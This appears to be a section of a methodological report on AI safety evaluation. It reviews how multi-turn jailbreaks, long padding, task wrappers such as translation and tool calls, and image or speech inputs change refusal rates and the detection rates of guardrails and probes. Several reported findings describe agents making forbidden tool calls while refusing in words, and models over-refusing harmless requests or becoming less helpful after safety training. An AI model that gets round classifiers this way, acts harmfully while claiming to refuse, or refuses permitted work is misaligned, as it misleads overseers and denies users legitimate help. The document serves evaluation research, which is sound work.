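A model can fail at any turn of a conversation, so its success rate depends on which replies are counted. *TAF-MED* (2026) scored every reply in 4,000 three-turn conversations with people who said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% at the first turn to 63.0% at the second, then fell to 53.1% at the third. In 71.6% of conversations, at least one reply was unsafe.

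A tester could report 53.1% or 71.6% from the same data, depending on which replies are scored. *SEMA-Auto* (2026) argues for scoring only the last reply, because counting a success at any of N turns is comparable to giving a single-turn attacker N attempts, which makes the multi-turn attack look more effective than it is. But a user who received dangerous advice at the second turn still has it even if the model becomes cautious at the third. For a test of generalization, I would score the reply to the fixed request, because only that reply has a counterpart in the plain condition. I would report harm at any turn separately.

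Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) compared five published multi-turn attacks in *MT-JailBench*, using the same judges and fixed limits on turns and retries, and the ranking of the attacks changed substantially. Reports of multi-turn results should therefore include the turn limit, number of retries and judge.

### Adding length alone

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) varied the length of the context without adding a dialogue. They padded harmful and harmless tasks for tool-using agents with between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens, placed either before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, encyclopedia articles on a related topic, or descriptions of other tasks.

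Adding random padding after the task raised GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks from about 5% with no padding to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its results section. GPT-5 refused most harmful tasks at every length tested. These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

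The models also became worse at harmless tasks, with GPT-4.1-nano's score falling from 80% to 40% and Grok's falling to zero at 200,000 tokens. Grok's lower refusal rate therefore did not make it more useful to someone with a harmful task, and some of GPT-4.1-nano's extra refusals may have been unrelated to safety. Both models' scores fell more slowly when the padding came before the task, so a length test also has to keep the position of the request constant.

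*Jailbreaking in the Haystack* (2025) reports that refusals fell much faster than ability as wholly harmless context grew, which is a more worrying pattern. The two studies used different models and filler, so their results don't contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that longer context weakens refusals.

### Length and dilution

Adding harmless text makes the input longer and also makes the harmful part a smaller share of it. Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, separated these effects in 15 guardrails, which are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. They used two sets of inputs, from 256 to 32,768 words long:

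- In the first set, neutral encyclopedia text surrounds a short harmful passage, so the harmful share shrinks as the input grows.
- In the second, copies of the harmful passage fill the whole input, so its length grows but the harmful share stays at 100%.

The share of unsafe inputs that the guardrails detected fell from 76.0% to 25.1% in the first set and from 85.4% to 67.5% in the second. If the two effects are additive, length accounts for about 18 of the 51 points lost and dilution for the other 33. That split may understate the effect of length, because each extra copy gives the classifier another chance to detect the harm.

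A further test supports dilution as the main cause. When Chen and colleagues gave six guardrails only the harmful passage, the guardrails caught 70.2% of unsafe inputs, compared with 47.8% for the full text. They caught 24.0% when the input was cut to the same size but kept random filler instead, so shortening the input helped only when it preserved the harmful part.

This result may not apply to refusals. A guardrail has to classify the whole input, but a chat model has to identify the request to answer it, so the request may remain prominent however much text surrounds it.

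### Classifiers trained on short inputs

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activations. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations but not on long inputs. Their long test inputs placed a request among code repositories, and the harmless inputs of this kind averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

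The simplest probe gives every token a score and averages them. Suppose the m tokens of a harmful request have an average score of a, and all the other tokens have an average score of b. The average over n tokens is then

b + (m/n)(a − b)

For a 100-token request in a 900,000-token input, m/n is 1/9,000, so the request hardly affects the result. The table shows the resulting shares of attacks missed (first three columns of figures) and harmless inputs wrongly flagged (last two).

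| Classifier | Missed: short | Missed: long | Missed: multi-turn | Flagged: long harmless | Flagged: multi-turn harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Attention probe, which weights tokens by relevance | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
| Attention probe using the highest-scoring short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
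| Attention probe using only the highest-scoring tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 44.0% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with a written prompt | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

Training on long inputs nearly eliminated the attention probe's misses on them, but took 22 times the training resources. Changing the probe's design worked almost as well without any long training data. The long training data reduced misses on multi-turn attacks only from 35.9% to 29.3%, even though every probe had already trained on such conversations. Length was therefore not the main difficulty in these attacks. In many of them, the harmful purpose becomes clear only over several turns, so a probe can process every message and still miss how the messages relate.

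A context test needs harmless inputs of the same length and structure as the attacks. The probe in the fifth row, for example, missed almost no long or multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged 44.0% of ordinary long inputs and 70.5% of harmless conversations about security.

### What the history contains

In 2024, Anil and colleagues showed that filling a long context with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests makes a model more likely to answer another one, and that the effect grows with the number of examples. This established long context as a safety problem, but each added example both lengthened the context and demonstrated compliance.

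Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, separated content from length more carefully. They placed up to 128 examples in the history as earlier turns, in which the assistant helped with both harmless and harmful requests, and then asked one of 1,404 new harmful questions. They varied the content by changing the mix of requests while keeping the number of examples constant, so the number of turns stayed the same and the length stayed similar.

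If models learned only that the assistant complies, the mix would make no difference. It did for all four models, although GPT-OSS-20B changed little and remained largely robust. Dai and Patel also kept the number of harmful examples constant and added harmless ones, then fitted this model to the results:

logit P = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1)

P is the chance that the model complies, logit P is log(P / (1 − P)), and N_h and N_b are the numbers of harmful and harmless examples. A negative β₂ means that harmless examples reduce compliance with the harmful question. β₂ was −0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and −0.18 for Llama-3.1-8B, close to zero for OLMo-3.1-32B, and slightly positive (+0.03) for GPT-OSS-20B. A longer history of harmless help therefore made two of the four models safer. Reordering the same mix of examples changed compliance by 13 to 35 points on the three less robust models.

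The effect can also depend on training. An earlier version of OLMo, trained only on example replies, complied more often as harmless examples accumulated. After the next training stage, which used preferences between replies, this effect was no longer detectable.

A single earlier exchange can change the result. Jordan compared making a request directly with making the same request, word for word, after the model had answered one harmless factual question on the same topic. The earlier question lowered compliance on all nine models, by 17.8 points overall. When the earlier exchange was instead an unrelated request that the model had refused, compliance rose by 16.8 points on Claude Opus 5 and fell significantly on five other models. The final requests asked for opinions, not harmful help, so the effect sizes may not apply to safety tests. The design does apply, and the results show that even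 a polite warm-up question is not a neutral baseline.

### A control for length

These designs can be combined into five versions. All five use the same system prompt and end with the same request. Versions 2 to 5 have the same total number of tokens.

| Version | What comes before the request | What the comparison with the previous version measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Plain | Nothing | – |
| 2. Long document | Neutral text in the same message | Length, including dilution |
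| 3. Neutral dialogue | The same text, spread over several exchanges | Division into turns |
| 4. Related dialogue | The same number of exchanges, on harmless matters close to the request | Topic |
| 5. Earlier compliance | As in version 4, but the assistant agrees to something improper along the way | Precedent |

Version 2 is the length-only control. Its filler must be harmless, which a tester can check the way Chen and colleagues did. They ran every passage of their encyclopedia text through a set of guardrails and discarded any passage that at least one guardrail flagged. The filler must also leave the correct response unchanged, so a handbook that mentions a planned discrimination audit would be unsuitable. A tester should use several fillers at each length, in case one has an effect of its own, and count tokens with the tokenizer of the model under test.

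Version 3 can't isolate turns perfectly, because a dialogue needs replies from the assistant, so some of the text comes from a different speaker. Short acknowledgments keep this change small. The tester can write these replies in advance, which gives every model the same history, or let each model write its own, which is more realistic but lets the histories differ. Scripted replies are better for comparing models if the tester also checks a sample of live conversations.

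Each version also needs a matched harmless request, to measure the harm gap, and an ordinary task, to check whether the model can still work at that length. Without the ordinary task, a tester could mistake Grok's collapse at 200,000 tokens for a purely safety-related change.

### One axis or two

Length and dialogue history should be separate axes, because a single scale from "short" to "long conversation" would conflate their effects. Hadeliya and colleagues changed refusals by adding text with no dialogue, and Jordan changed compliance by adding one short exchange. Training on long inputs fixed the Gemini probe's failures on those inputs but left most of its failures on conversations. Length and dialogue history can also have opposite effects, since harmless turns made two of Dai and Patel's models safer even though those turns lengthened the input.

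The evidence is incomplete because none of these studies varied length and number of turns independently for the same harmful requests. The probe results concern detection, not refusal, and Jordan's requests were not harmful. Running versions 1 to 3 above at several lengths and turn counts would supply part of the missing evidence.

For now, testers can keep conversational context as a heading, but they should record length in tokens separately from history, and list the number of turns and the type of content under history. They should also record position and speaker, and hold them constant in tests that don't study them. Results from scripted conversations of two to six turns support claims about short dialogues, but provide little evidence about a single request at the end of a 200,000-token document.

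## Varying the task wrapped around a request

The task wrapper is the operation that a model performs on harmful content. For example, a manager who wants to hide women's applications can ask an assistant for instructions, give it a half-written script to finish, or tell it to change the relevant setting itself. The table lists eight kinds of wrapper and what a tester might count as harmful output for each.

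| Wrapper | The hiring request | Harmful output |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The manager asks how to set the filter | Instructions that work |
| Summarize | The manager supplies a guide to hiding women's applications and asks for a summary | A summary that keeps the usable steps |
| Translate | The manager asks for the same guide in Hindi | A usable translation, if the policy forbids one |
| Classify | The manager asks whether the guide breaks discrimination law | A label that wrongly clears it |
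| Complete code | The manager supplies half of a script | Code that would apply the filter |
| Fill a form | The manager supplies a blank settings form | A completed form that specifies the filter |
| Call a tool | The assistant can change the software's settings | A call that sets the filter, even if the reply is a refusal |
| Operate a browser | The assistant is logged in to the hiring website | Clicks or typing that set the filter |

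A new framing changes the reason for the request, while a new wrapper changes what the model has to produce. A request for a short story about the filter does both, so a tester should record both. Wrappers also differ from surface form. A message written in Hindi has a different surface form, but an English message that asks for a Hindi translation has a different wrapper. (Instructions to decode an encoded request count as a wrapper too.)

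### Deciding what counts as harmful

The tasks wrapped around a harmful request differ in what the model contributes. When the model answers a question or writes code, it supplies the harmful content itself. When it summarizes, translates or classifies text, the user already has that content. When it calls a tool or operates a browser, it can cause the harm directly.

Mou and colleagues included multiple-choice questions and safety judgments in SG-Bench alongside open questions, so scoring refusals alone doesn't work. A model asked to judge whether a text is safe should give the right label, and a refusal would be a failure.

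Translation and summarization are harder to settle. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model should stop when it meets harmful material, even if the task itself is harmless. They cite a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest. They add that a French translation of an English text on how to bully people could enable bullying in French-speaking communities.

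On the other hand, content moderators, courts and journalists need faithful translations of harmful texts, and a model that refuses them all would obstruct legitimate work. A translation also adds little information to the original. Chu, Qu and colleagues scored harmful replies from 1 to 5 for how closely they followed the user's material, and translations averaged 4.94. The new harm comes mostly from the text reaching more readers, so it depends on who they are. A tester can't tell that from the text alone and has to write the policy down in advance.

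Chu, Qu and colleagues combined 1,357 harmful texts with nine tasks that are harmless in themselves, and tested nine models on the combinations. The average rate of harmful replies was 51.2% for translation and 40.0% for summarization, but only 7.1% for writing new posts on the text's topic. Averaged across the tasks, the rate was 35.5% for GPT-5.2, 38.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 4.3% for Llama 3.

OpenAI's moderation classifier labeled the replies, and its labels matched human judgments about 80% of the time. The classifier detects harmful subject matter, so it can flag a faithful translation of a violent text whether the user is an extremist or a court interpreter. Under a policy that permits such translations, many of the replies counted as failures would be correct.

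### Replacing answers with summaries

Fu and colleagues called summarization "weakly aligned" in the title of a 2023 paper, which the survey *Against The Achilles' Heel* (2024) lists. *Multitask Mayhem* (2024) then reported three models with an attack success rate of 0% when they had to generate text. The highest rate for translation was 91.8%, on GPT-4o-mini, and the highest for classification was 80.4%, on Llama-3.1-8B. If a scorer counts compliance as success, faithful translations and accurate labels could produce high rates even when they are harmless.

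*Navigating the Sea of LLM Evaluation* (Gugg, Niederländer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the scoring rule matters. It replaces the original task in four established benchmarks with summarization. Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench contain harmful requests, while ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts contain both hateful or toxic text and harmless text. The table gives percentages before and after the switch, using only the harmful half of the last two benchmarks.

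| Model | Do-Not-Answer: refused | HarmBench: attack success | ToxiGen: toxic replies | RealToxicityPrompts: toxic replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 96.6 → 77.4 | 3.5 → 2.0 | 0.0 → 2.4 | 5.9 → 3.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.0 → 37.5 | 39.0 → 25.0 | 1.5 → 29.0 | 3.2 → 18.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.9 → 41.0 | 89.0 → 13.0 | 1.4 → 34.3 | 5.9 → 24.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 97.6 → 55.3 | 17.5 → 11.5 | 0.0 → 19.8 | 0.5 → 17.6 |
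| DeepSeek-7B | 97.0 → 65.5 | 31.5 → 29.5 | 0.8 → 28.5 | 3.2 → 21.3 |

Summarization made every model look less safe on Do-Not-Answer and ToxiGen, and slightly or much safer on HarmBench. Gugg and colleagues also compared each prompt with itself, using a paired odds ratio:

OR = b / c

Here b is the number of prompts that got a harmful reply only under the original task, and c is the number that got one only under summarization. For Mistral on HarmBench the ratio was 39, which fits 156 prompts whose replies became safe and 4 whose replies became harmful, out of 200. On Do-Not-Answer and the hateful half of ToxiGen, the ratios ranged from 0.01 to 0.18, which means replies became harmful for many more prompts than they became safe.

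The scoring probably explains a good part of the shift under summarization, which Gugg and colleagues call alarming because companies use models to summarize so much material. Their system prompt told the model to summarize the intent of the input and not to carry it out. If the input asks how to commit a crime, an obedient model would reply that the user wants to know how to commit it, which helps nobody do so. Do-Not-Answer counts this kind of reply as a failure because it isn't a refusal, while HarmBench counts it as safe because it doesn't carry out the harmful behavior.

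Similarly, an accurate summary of a hateful sentence repeats the hateful claim, so a toxicity classifier may flag the summary. At most 1.2% of the summaries of harmless inputs were toxic, so the toxicity seems to have come from the input.

Gugg and colleagues ran all four benchmarks' classifiers on every reply, and the classifiers mostly disagreed. Cohen's kappa between the Do-Not-Answer and HarmBench classifiers was 0.19 on replies to Do-Not-Answer and 0.38 on replies to HarmBench. The five models date from 2023 and 2024, so the rates are of little use for judging current models. The study is more useful as evidence that a benchmark's scoring rule stops working when the task changes. Before comparing two wrappers, a tester should write a new scoring rule for the second and check it against human labels.

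### From chat to browsers and tools

Wrappers that involve actions avoid part of this problem, because the correct response usually stays the same. If a model should refuse to explain how to set a discriminatory filter, it should also refuse to set one.

*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau et al., 2024) tests whether refusals learned in chat carry over to agents that operate a web browser. Its 100 harmful browser tasks include many adapted from chat requests with as few changes as possible. For example, a request to write a harmful message became a request to write and send it. Without any jailbreak, GPT-4o attempted 12% of the harmful requests in chat and 74% as a browser agent.

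The published version, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents* (2025), describes a separate scoring method for each kind of harm. For 47 tasks that produce harmful content, a language model judged the text the agent typed. For 43 tasks with many possible routes to the harm, a language model judged the agent's list of actions. For the other 10, the websites counted specific events, such as more than three attempts to log in to someone's account. All three methods measure whether the agent tried to cause the harm, even if it failed.

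Coding agents showed a smaller change. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports a study in which turning a model into a coding agent multiplied attack success by 1.6 on average. At most a third of the outputs ran without changes, so counting only working code would give much lower success rates than counting any attempt.

Newer models still have the problem. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) used matched versions of requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. One version was plain chat, and another gave the model tools, such as one for changing a student's grade. Twenty fixed rules checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as asking for protected data or skipping a required approval. The rules also flagged 1.4–3.4% of runs with harmless requests.

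| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe tool calls: all harmful requests | Unsafe tool calls: requests refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 54.4% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 35.4% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 28.9% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63.3% | 17.2% | 13.2% |
| Command R7B | 66.7% | 11.2% | 9.8% |

The last column is only a little lower than the column before it, so a model's refusal in chat gives little information about whether it will make an unsafe call for the same request. If refusals carried over from chat, the last column would be close to zero. Compared with a neutral system prompt, one with safety reminders reduced the last column's rate for every model. The rate fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma but only from 63% to 39% for Qwen.

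*Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested larger commercial and open models and scored each run's final reply and tool calls separately. Under a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no forbidden calls in 80% of runs, compared with 21–33% for the other five models, including GPT-5.2. Models sometimes made a forbidden call and then refused in the reply, a pattern that AgentHarm, an earlier benchmark of harmful agent tasks, had also reported. When the system prompt encouraged tool use, 79.3% of GPT-5.2's refusals and 7.2% of Claude's came with forbidden calls.

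These figures need careful interpretation because most of the scenarios used jailbreak techniques, so their framing differed from that of a plain request. In four of the six domains, the scoring also treated any call to a tool that returned sensitive data as forbidden. A model that opened a record and then declined to share its contents would therefore count as refusing in words while taking a forbidden action, though it had exposed less than a model that passed the record on.

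#### Tool use and avoidance

A model can also score well by rarely using tools. The rate of unsafe calls is the product of two other rates:

P(unsafe call) = P(any call) × P(unsafe, given a call)

Command R7B called tools for only 11% of harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe. It also called tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama, so its low rate on harmful requests partly reflects low tool use overall.

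Cartagena and Teixeira interpret Claude's lead in a similar way, because Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. This comparison is unfair to a cautious model, because if it recognizes most harmful requests and makes no call for them, the remaining runs are mainly its mistakes. Testers want a model to make no call on harmful requests, and this is a fault only if it extends to harmless ones. Reports should therefore give the rate of tool use for both kinds of request.

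Most of DeepSeek V3.2's apparent safety gain under the prompt that encouraged tool use came from runs with no tool calls. The share of runs without forbidden calls rose from 21% to 50%, while the share with no calls at all rose from 7% to 35%. Among runs with a call, the share without forbidden calls rose only from 14% to 22%.

#### Separating the tool from the wording

Gupta and colleagues changed two things at once, because the versions with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them. They acknowledge that they can't attribute the difference to the tools alone. Cartagena and Teixeira offer some evidence on the wording, since half of their prompts named the tool and half described only the goal. The wording made a statistically significant difference for only one of the six models, GPT-5.2, which was about 10 points less safe when the prompt named the tool.

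Four versions of each request would separate the changes better:

1. The chat request, with no tools.
2. The same words, with tools available.
3. A request to carry out the action, with the same tools.
4. The request from version 3, given to a full browser agent.

Comparing versions 1 and 2 measures the effect of having tools, comparing 2 and 3 the effect of asking for an action, and comparing 3 and 4 the effect of the agent software and the web pages it adds to the model's input. Kumar and colleagues ran some similar intermediate versions, including one that added a web page's code to the chat request. Moving from version 3 to 4 changes the conversational context as well as the wrapper, so a tester should record both.

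### Why safe behavior may not carry over to new tasks

Developers could respond to these failures by adding more tasks to safety training. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that this may not be enough, because safe execution can be harder to generalize than execution alone. Suppose an agent learns to fly a drone to several destinations. It can easily work out the direct route to a new destination from the routes it has learned. But if the drone must also avoid obstacles, a small change in destination can require a very different route.

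They measure this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of a change in a function's output to the change in its input. A function with a high constant can give very different outputs for similar inputs, and earlier theory links a high constant to harder generalization. Here the input is a description of the task and the output is the best way to carry it out.

#### The theorem

The theory covers a simple control problem, in which a system moves from one state to the next by the rule

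x_{t+1} = A x_t + B u_t + D w_t

where x is the state, u is the agent's action and w is a disturbance. At each step the agent receives the reward −xᵀQx − uᵀRu, which penalizes certain states and large actions. The matrix Q defines the task, and everything else stays fixed. The agent multiplies the state by a matrix K(Q) to choose its action. K_unsafe gives the highest expected reward, while K_safe gives the highest reward under the worst disturbances of a limited total size.

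Slutzky and colleagues prove that

Lip(K_safe) ≥ c · Lip(K_unsafe), where c = α³ / (‖A‖(2 + 4‖B‖²‖R⁻¹‖))

Lip is the Lipschitz constant, and ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector. The number α is at most 1 and measures how far A, B and R have their strongest effects in the same direction. The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Stability margin:** ‖A‖ is far enough below 1, so the system settles quickly without any action.
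- **Symmetric commutativity:** A, B and D are symmetric, and these matrices and R give the same result in whatever order they are multiplied. The problem then splits into separate one-dimensional problems.
- **Alignment regularity:** in at least one of the directions that determine α, both the previous state and the disturbances affect the next state.

The coefficient c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. For example, if ‖B‖, ‖R⁻¹‖ and α all equal 1, then c = 1/(6‖A‖). The stability margin requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26, but c exceeds 1 only when ‖A‖ is below about 0.17. c is largest when ‖A‖ is near zero, where the best ordinary controller hardly depends on the task. In simulations, the estimated constant was consistently higher for the safe controller, even when the assumptions failed or c was below 1.

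#### The experiments

The experiments trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or an ordinary one that ignored safety. The table shows how far each agent's actions differed from its teacher's. The units vary between settings, so the errors are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, limited data | Safe | 2.16 | 4,018.10 |
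| Linear system, limited data | Ordinary | 1.36 | 33.76 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe: avoids banned areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Safe: withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Simulated quadcopter | Ordinary | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer records | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| Customer records | Ordinary | 15.77 | 16.93 |

Only the customer-records setting used language models. The teacher was GPT-5.2, prompted with or without safety requirements, and the agent was a Llama model with about a billion parameters. With the safety requirements, the teacher notified users before saving personal information, for example, and warned them about invalid email addresses. On new tasks, the agent's error rose by 57% when the teacher had these requirements and by 7% when it didn't.

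These errors measure imitation rather than harm, since an agent can depart from a safe teacher without doing anything dangerous. Slutzky and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only learning by imitation, that their theorem covers disturbances but not forbidden states, and that it uses the Lipschitz constant as a stand-in for generalization.

The link to task wrappers is also indirect, because the tasks in these experiments are different legitimate jobs, whereas a wrapper changes the operation and keeps the harmful purpose. A refusal can be the same for every wrapper, so the argument doesn't predict that refusals will fail to transfer from chat to tools. It applies better where safe behavior depends on the task, as when a model should label a harmful guide accurately but decline to follow it.

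#### Evidence that safety can transfer

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that carry some risk. In one, a user asks the agent to send firefighters to a burning building, and refusing could be among the least safe responses. The study therefore scores safety and helpfulness separately instead of using the refusal rate.

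Initially, all 19 open models tested scored poorly on safety, typically because they acted before gathering enough information. Plaut trained four models on preferences between safer and less safe runs of 72 tasks, and they became much safer on the other 72 tasks. About 84% of the gain remained after later training for helpfulness. So safety gains can transfer to new tasks, at least within one benchmark.

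Some of this transfer may come from a general habit of acting less. Across all the training methods, safer models were less helpful (R² = 0.77), even though the training data included runs that scored well on both safety and helpfulness, such as ones where the agent looked up the relevant information and offered the user clear options. The models learned a cautious habit that works on many tasks, but they didn't learn to judge when a task calls for caution. This is compatible with the theory, since a uniform habit is much simpler than a response that varies with the task.

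## Varying the modality

A request can keep its wording and its task but reach the model as a photograph or a voice recording instead of typed text. Studies of modality often mix this change with two others. In one, the typed words look harmless and the harmful content is in an attached picture. In the other, the words and the picture are each harmless on their own but harmful together. The table applies all three changes to the hiring request.

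| Change | The hiring request after the change | Recognition check |
|---|---|---|
| Same words, another channel | The manager photographs the typed sentence, or reads it aloud | Can the model transcribe text in this form? |
| Harm in the picture | The manager types "Set it up like this" and attaches a diagram that sends every woman's application to a hidden folder | Can the model say what the diagram shows? |
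| Harm in the combination | The manager types "Hide everyone on this list" and attaches a list of all the women who applied | Can the model say what the user wants to achieve? |

Only the change of channel keeps the request the same. A tester who moves the harm into a picture also removes the words that named it, so a lower refusal rate may come from the missing words. When the harm comes from combining a picture with text, there is no original text request to compare with, because neither part is a harmful request on its own. MLCommons gives the example of a picture of a bleach container with the question "Should I drink this?" A tester can create a text version by describing the picture, but in doing so also shows the model which details matter.

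### Recognition checks

As with encodings, a model that can't read a picture can look safe. When the harmful content is in the picture, the result depends on the scoring rule. For example, a model might mistake the diagram for an ordinary filing system and help to set one up. That reply is a failure if the scorer counts refusals and a success if the scorer counts harmful replies, but neither result measures the effect of safety training.

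When a picture and text are harmful in combination, the model may understand each one but miss how they relate, so the tester has to ask about the user's aim as well as the picture. The tester should ask these questions in a separate conversation so that they don't alert the model to the danger. The transcription check also needs harmless sentences in the same format, because a model may refuse to transcribe a harmful sentence that it can read.

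*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) asks models questions about pictures that don't contain the answers, and counts refusals that cite missing visual evidence separately from other refusals. A safety test could make the same distinction, since "I can't make out the text" is not a judgment about harm.

### The effect of attaching any picture

Moving a request into a picture also adds an image to the input, which can change the model's behavior whatever the image shows. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) kept the full request in typed text and attached the same blank image to every prompt. The table shows the share of harmless requests that four commercial models refused without and with the image. The borderline requests touched on sensitive topics.

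| Model | Neutral requests | Borderline requests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% |

The blank image lowered attack success on harmful requests by 5 to 18 percentage points, but it also increased over-refusal considerably. Users might attach pictures more often to risky requests, in which case some extra caution would make sense. However, the effect varied with the color and size of the blank image, which are unrelated to risk.

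On an open Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, blank images of three sizes raised refusals from 54% to between 73% and 86%. Extra input length doesn't explain the increase, because harmless filler text of about the same length in tokens left refusals at 47–54%. Three other open models showed no increase in refusals of harmless requests, so a tester can't apply one correction to every model.

A comparison of text and picture requests therefore needs a middle condition, in which the request is typed and a blank picture is attached. Just as the template-only condition separates two effects for encodings, this condition separates the effect of attaching a picture from the effect of moving the words into it. This matters most when the two effects have opposite signs, because they can then cancel out and make a model look unaffected.

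### Switching channels in MUSE

In *MUSE*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) sent the same words through different channels. The study included 11,700 runs on 200 harmful goals and six models. Their software draws text onto a blank canvas, reads it aloud with a synthetic voice, or combines the two as video. About 4,800 of the runs were direct requests, with each goal sent once in every channel that the model accepts. The table gives the refusal rates.

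| Model | Text | Image | Speech | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

Pictures changed the refusal rate by at most 4 points for five of the six models. GPT-4o seems to be the exception, but none of its valid replies to pictured requests fully complied. A model can refuse less without becoming more harmful because the refusal rate leaves out empty and unusable replies.

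Speech changed them by at most 3 points on the four models that accept it. This is reassuring for clean synthetic speech, but the test did not cover accents, hesitations or background noise. A real voice can also suggest the speaker's age or mood, which changes the framing as well as the modality.

The most informative part of the study is a probe that changes the channel from turn to turn while the goal stays the same. An attacking model held conversations of up to ten turns, either escalating gradually from harmless questions or applying heavy pressure from the first turn. Half of these conversations were entirely typed, and in the other half the turns rotated through the channels the target model accepts.

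With rotation, full compliance fell from 28.5% to 24.0% of conversations under gradual escalation and from 27.5% to 24.1% under pressure. It should have risen if safety training were much weaker in some channels. Wang and colleagues made 24 paired comparisons, covering two procedures, six models and two definitions of success. None showed a reliable increase, and only one decrease, of 11.9 points on GPT-4o, remained reliable after correction for the number of comparisons.

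Across all the conversations, including those that failed, rotation made success neither quicker nor more likely. Among the gradually escalating conversations that succeeded, those with rotation took fewer turns on average on all six models, for example 4.5 instead of 5.8 on Claude Sonnet 4.6. This comparison could easily mislead because it leaves out the failed conversations. If rotation mainly stops attacks that would have succeeded late, the average number of turns falls even if no attack succeeds sooner.

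The study does not report checking whether the models read the images correctly, or testing harmless requests in the same channels, so the small decreases could reflect misread images or greater caution when an image is attached. GPT-4o's decrease may come from the same unusable replies that lowered its refusal rate. Human annotators confirmed only 58% of the replies that the automatic judge had labeled as full compliance. The judge's errors inflate the absolute rates more than they affect the comparison, because the same judge scored both sides.

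### When the picture carries the harm

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, compared words in a picture with a harmful picture, using 472 harmful requests and ten open models. The table shows refusal rates. In its last two columns, the typed text was always the same neutral instruction to list the steps for the activity in the image.

| Model | Typed request | Typed request, blank picture | Request written in the picture | Harmful picture |
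|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 72.3% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 95.1% | 89.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 97.6% | 88.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 93.9% | 50.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 87.1% | 55.4% |
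| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 99.5% | 89.1% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 61.7% | 10.4% |

All ten models refused the harmful picture 6 to 51 points less often than the written request. Moving the words into the picture had a smaller effect on most models, and two refused slightly more often. Averaging the last two columns as "image attacks" would hide this difference.

When the request was shown as a picture of words, Qwen3-VL-2B's refusals were 13 points lower than when it was typed alone and 23 points lower than when it was typed alongside a blank picture. Refusals to typed requests were therefore 10 points higher with the blank picture than without it. This only approximately separates the effect of adding a picture from the effect of moving the words into it, because the typed instruction changed as well.

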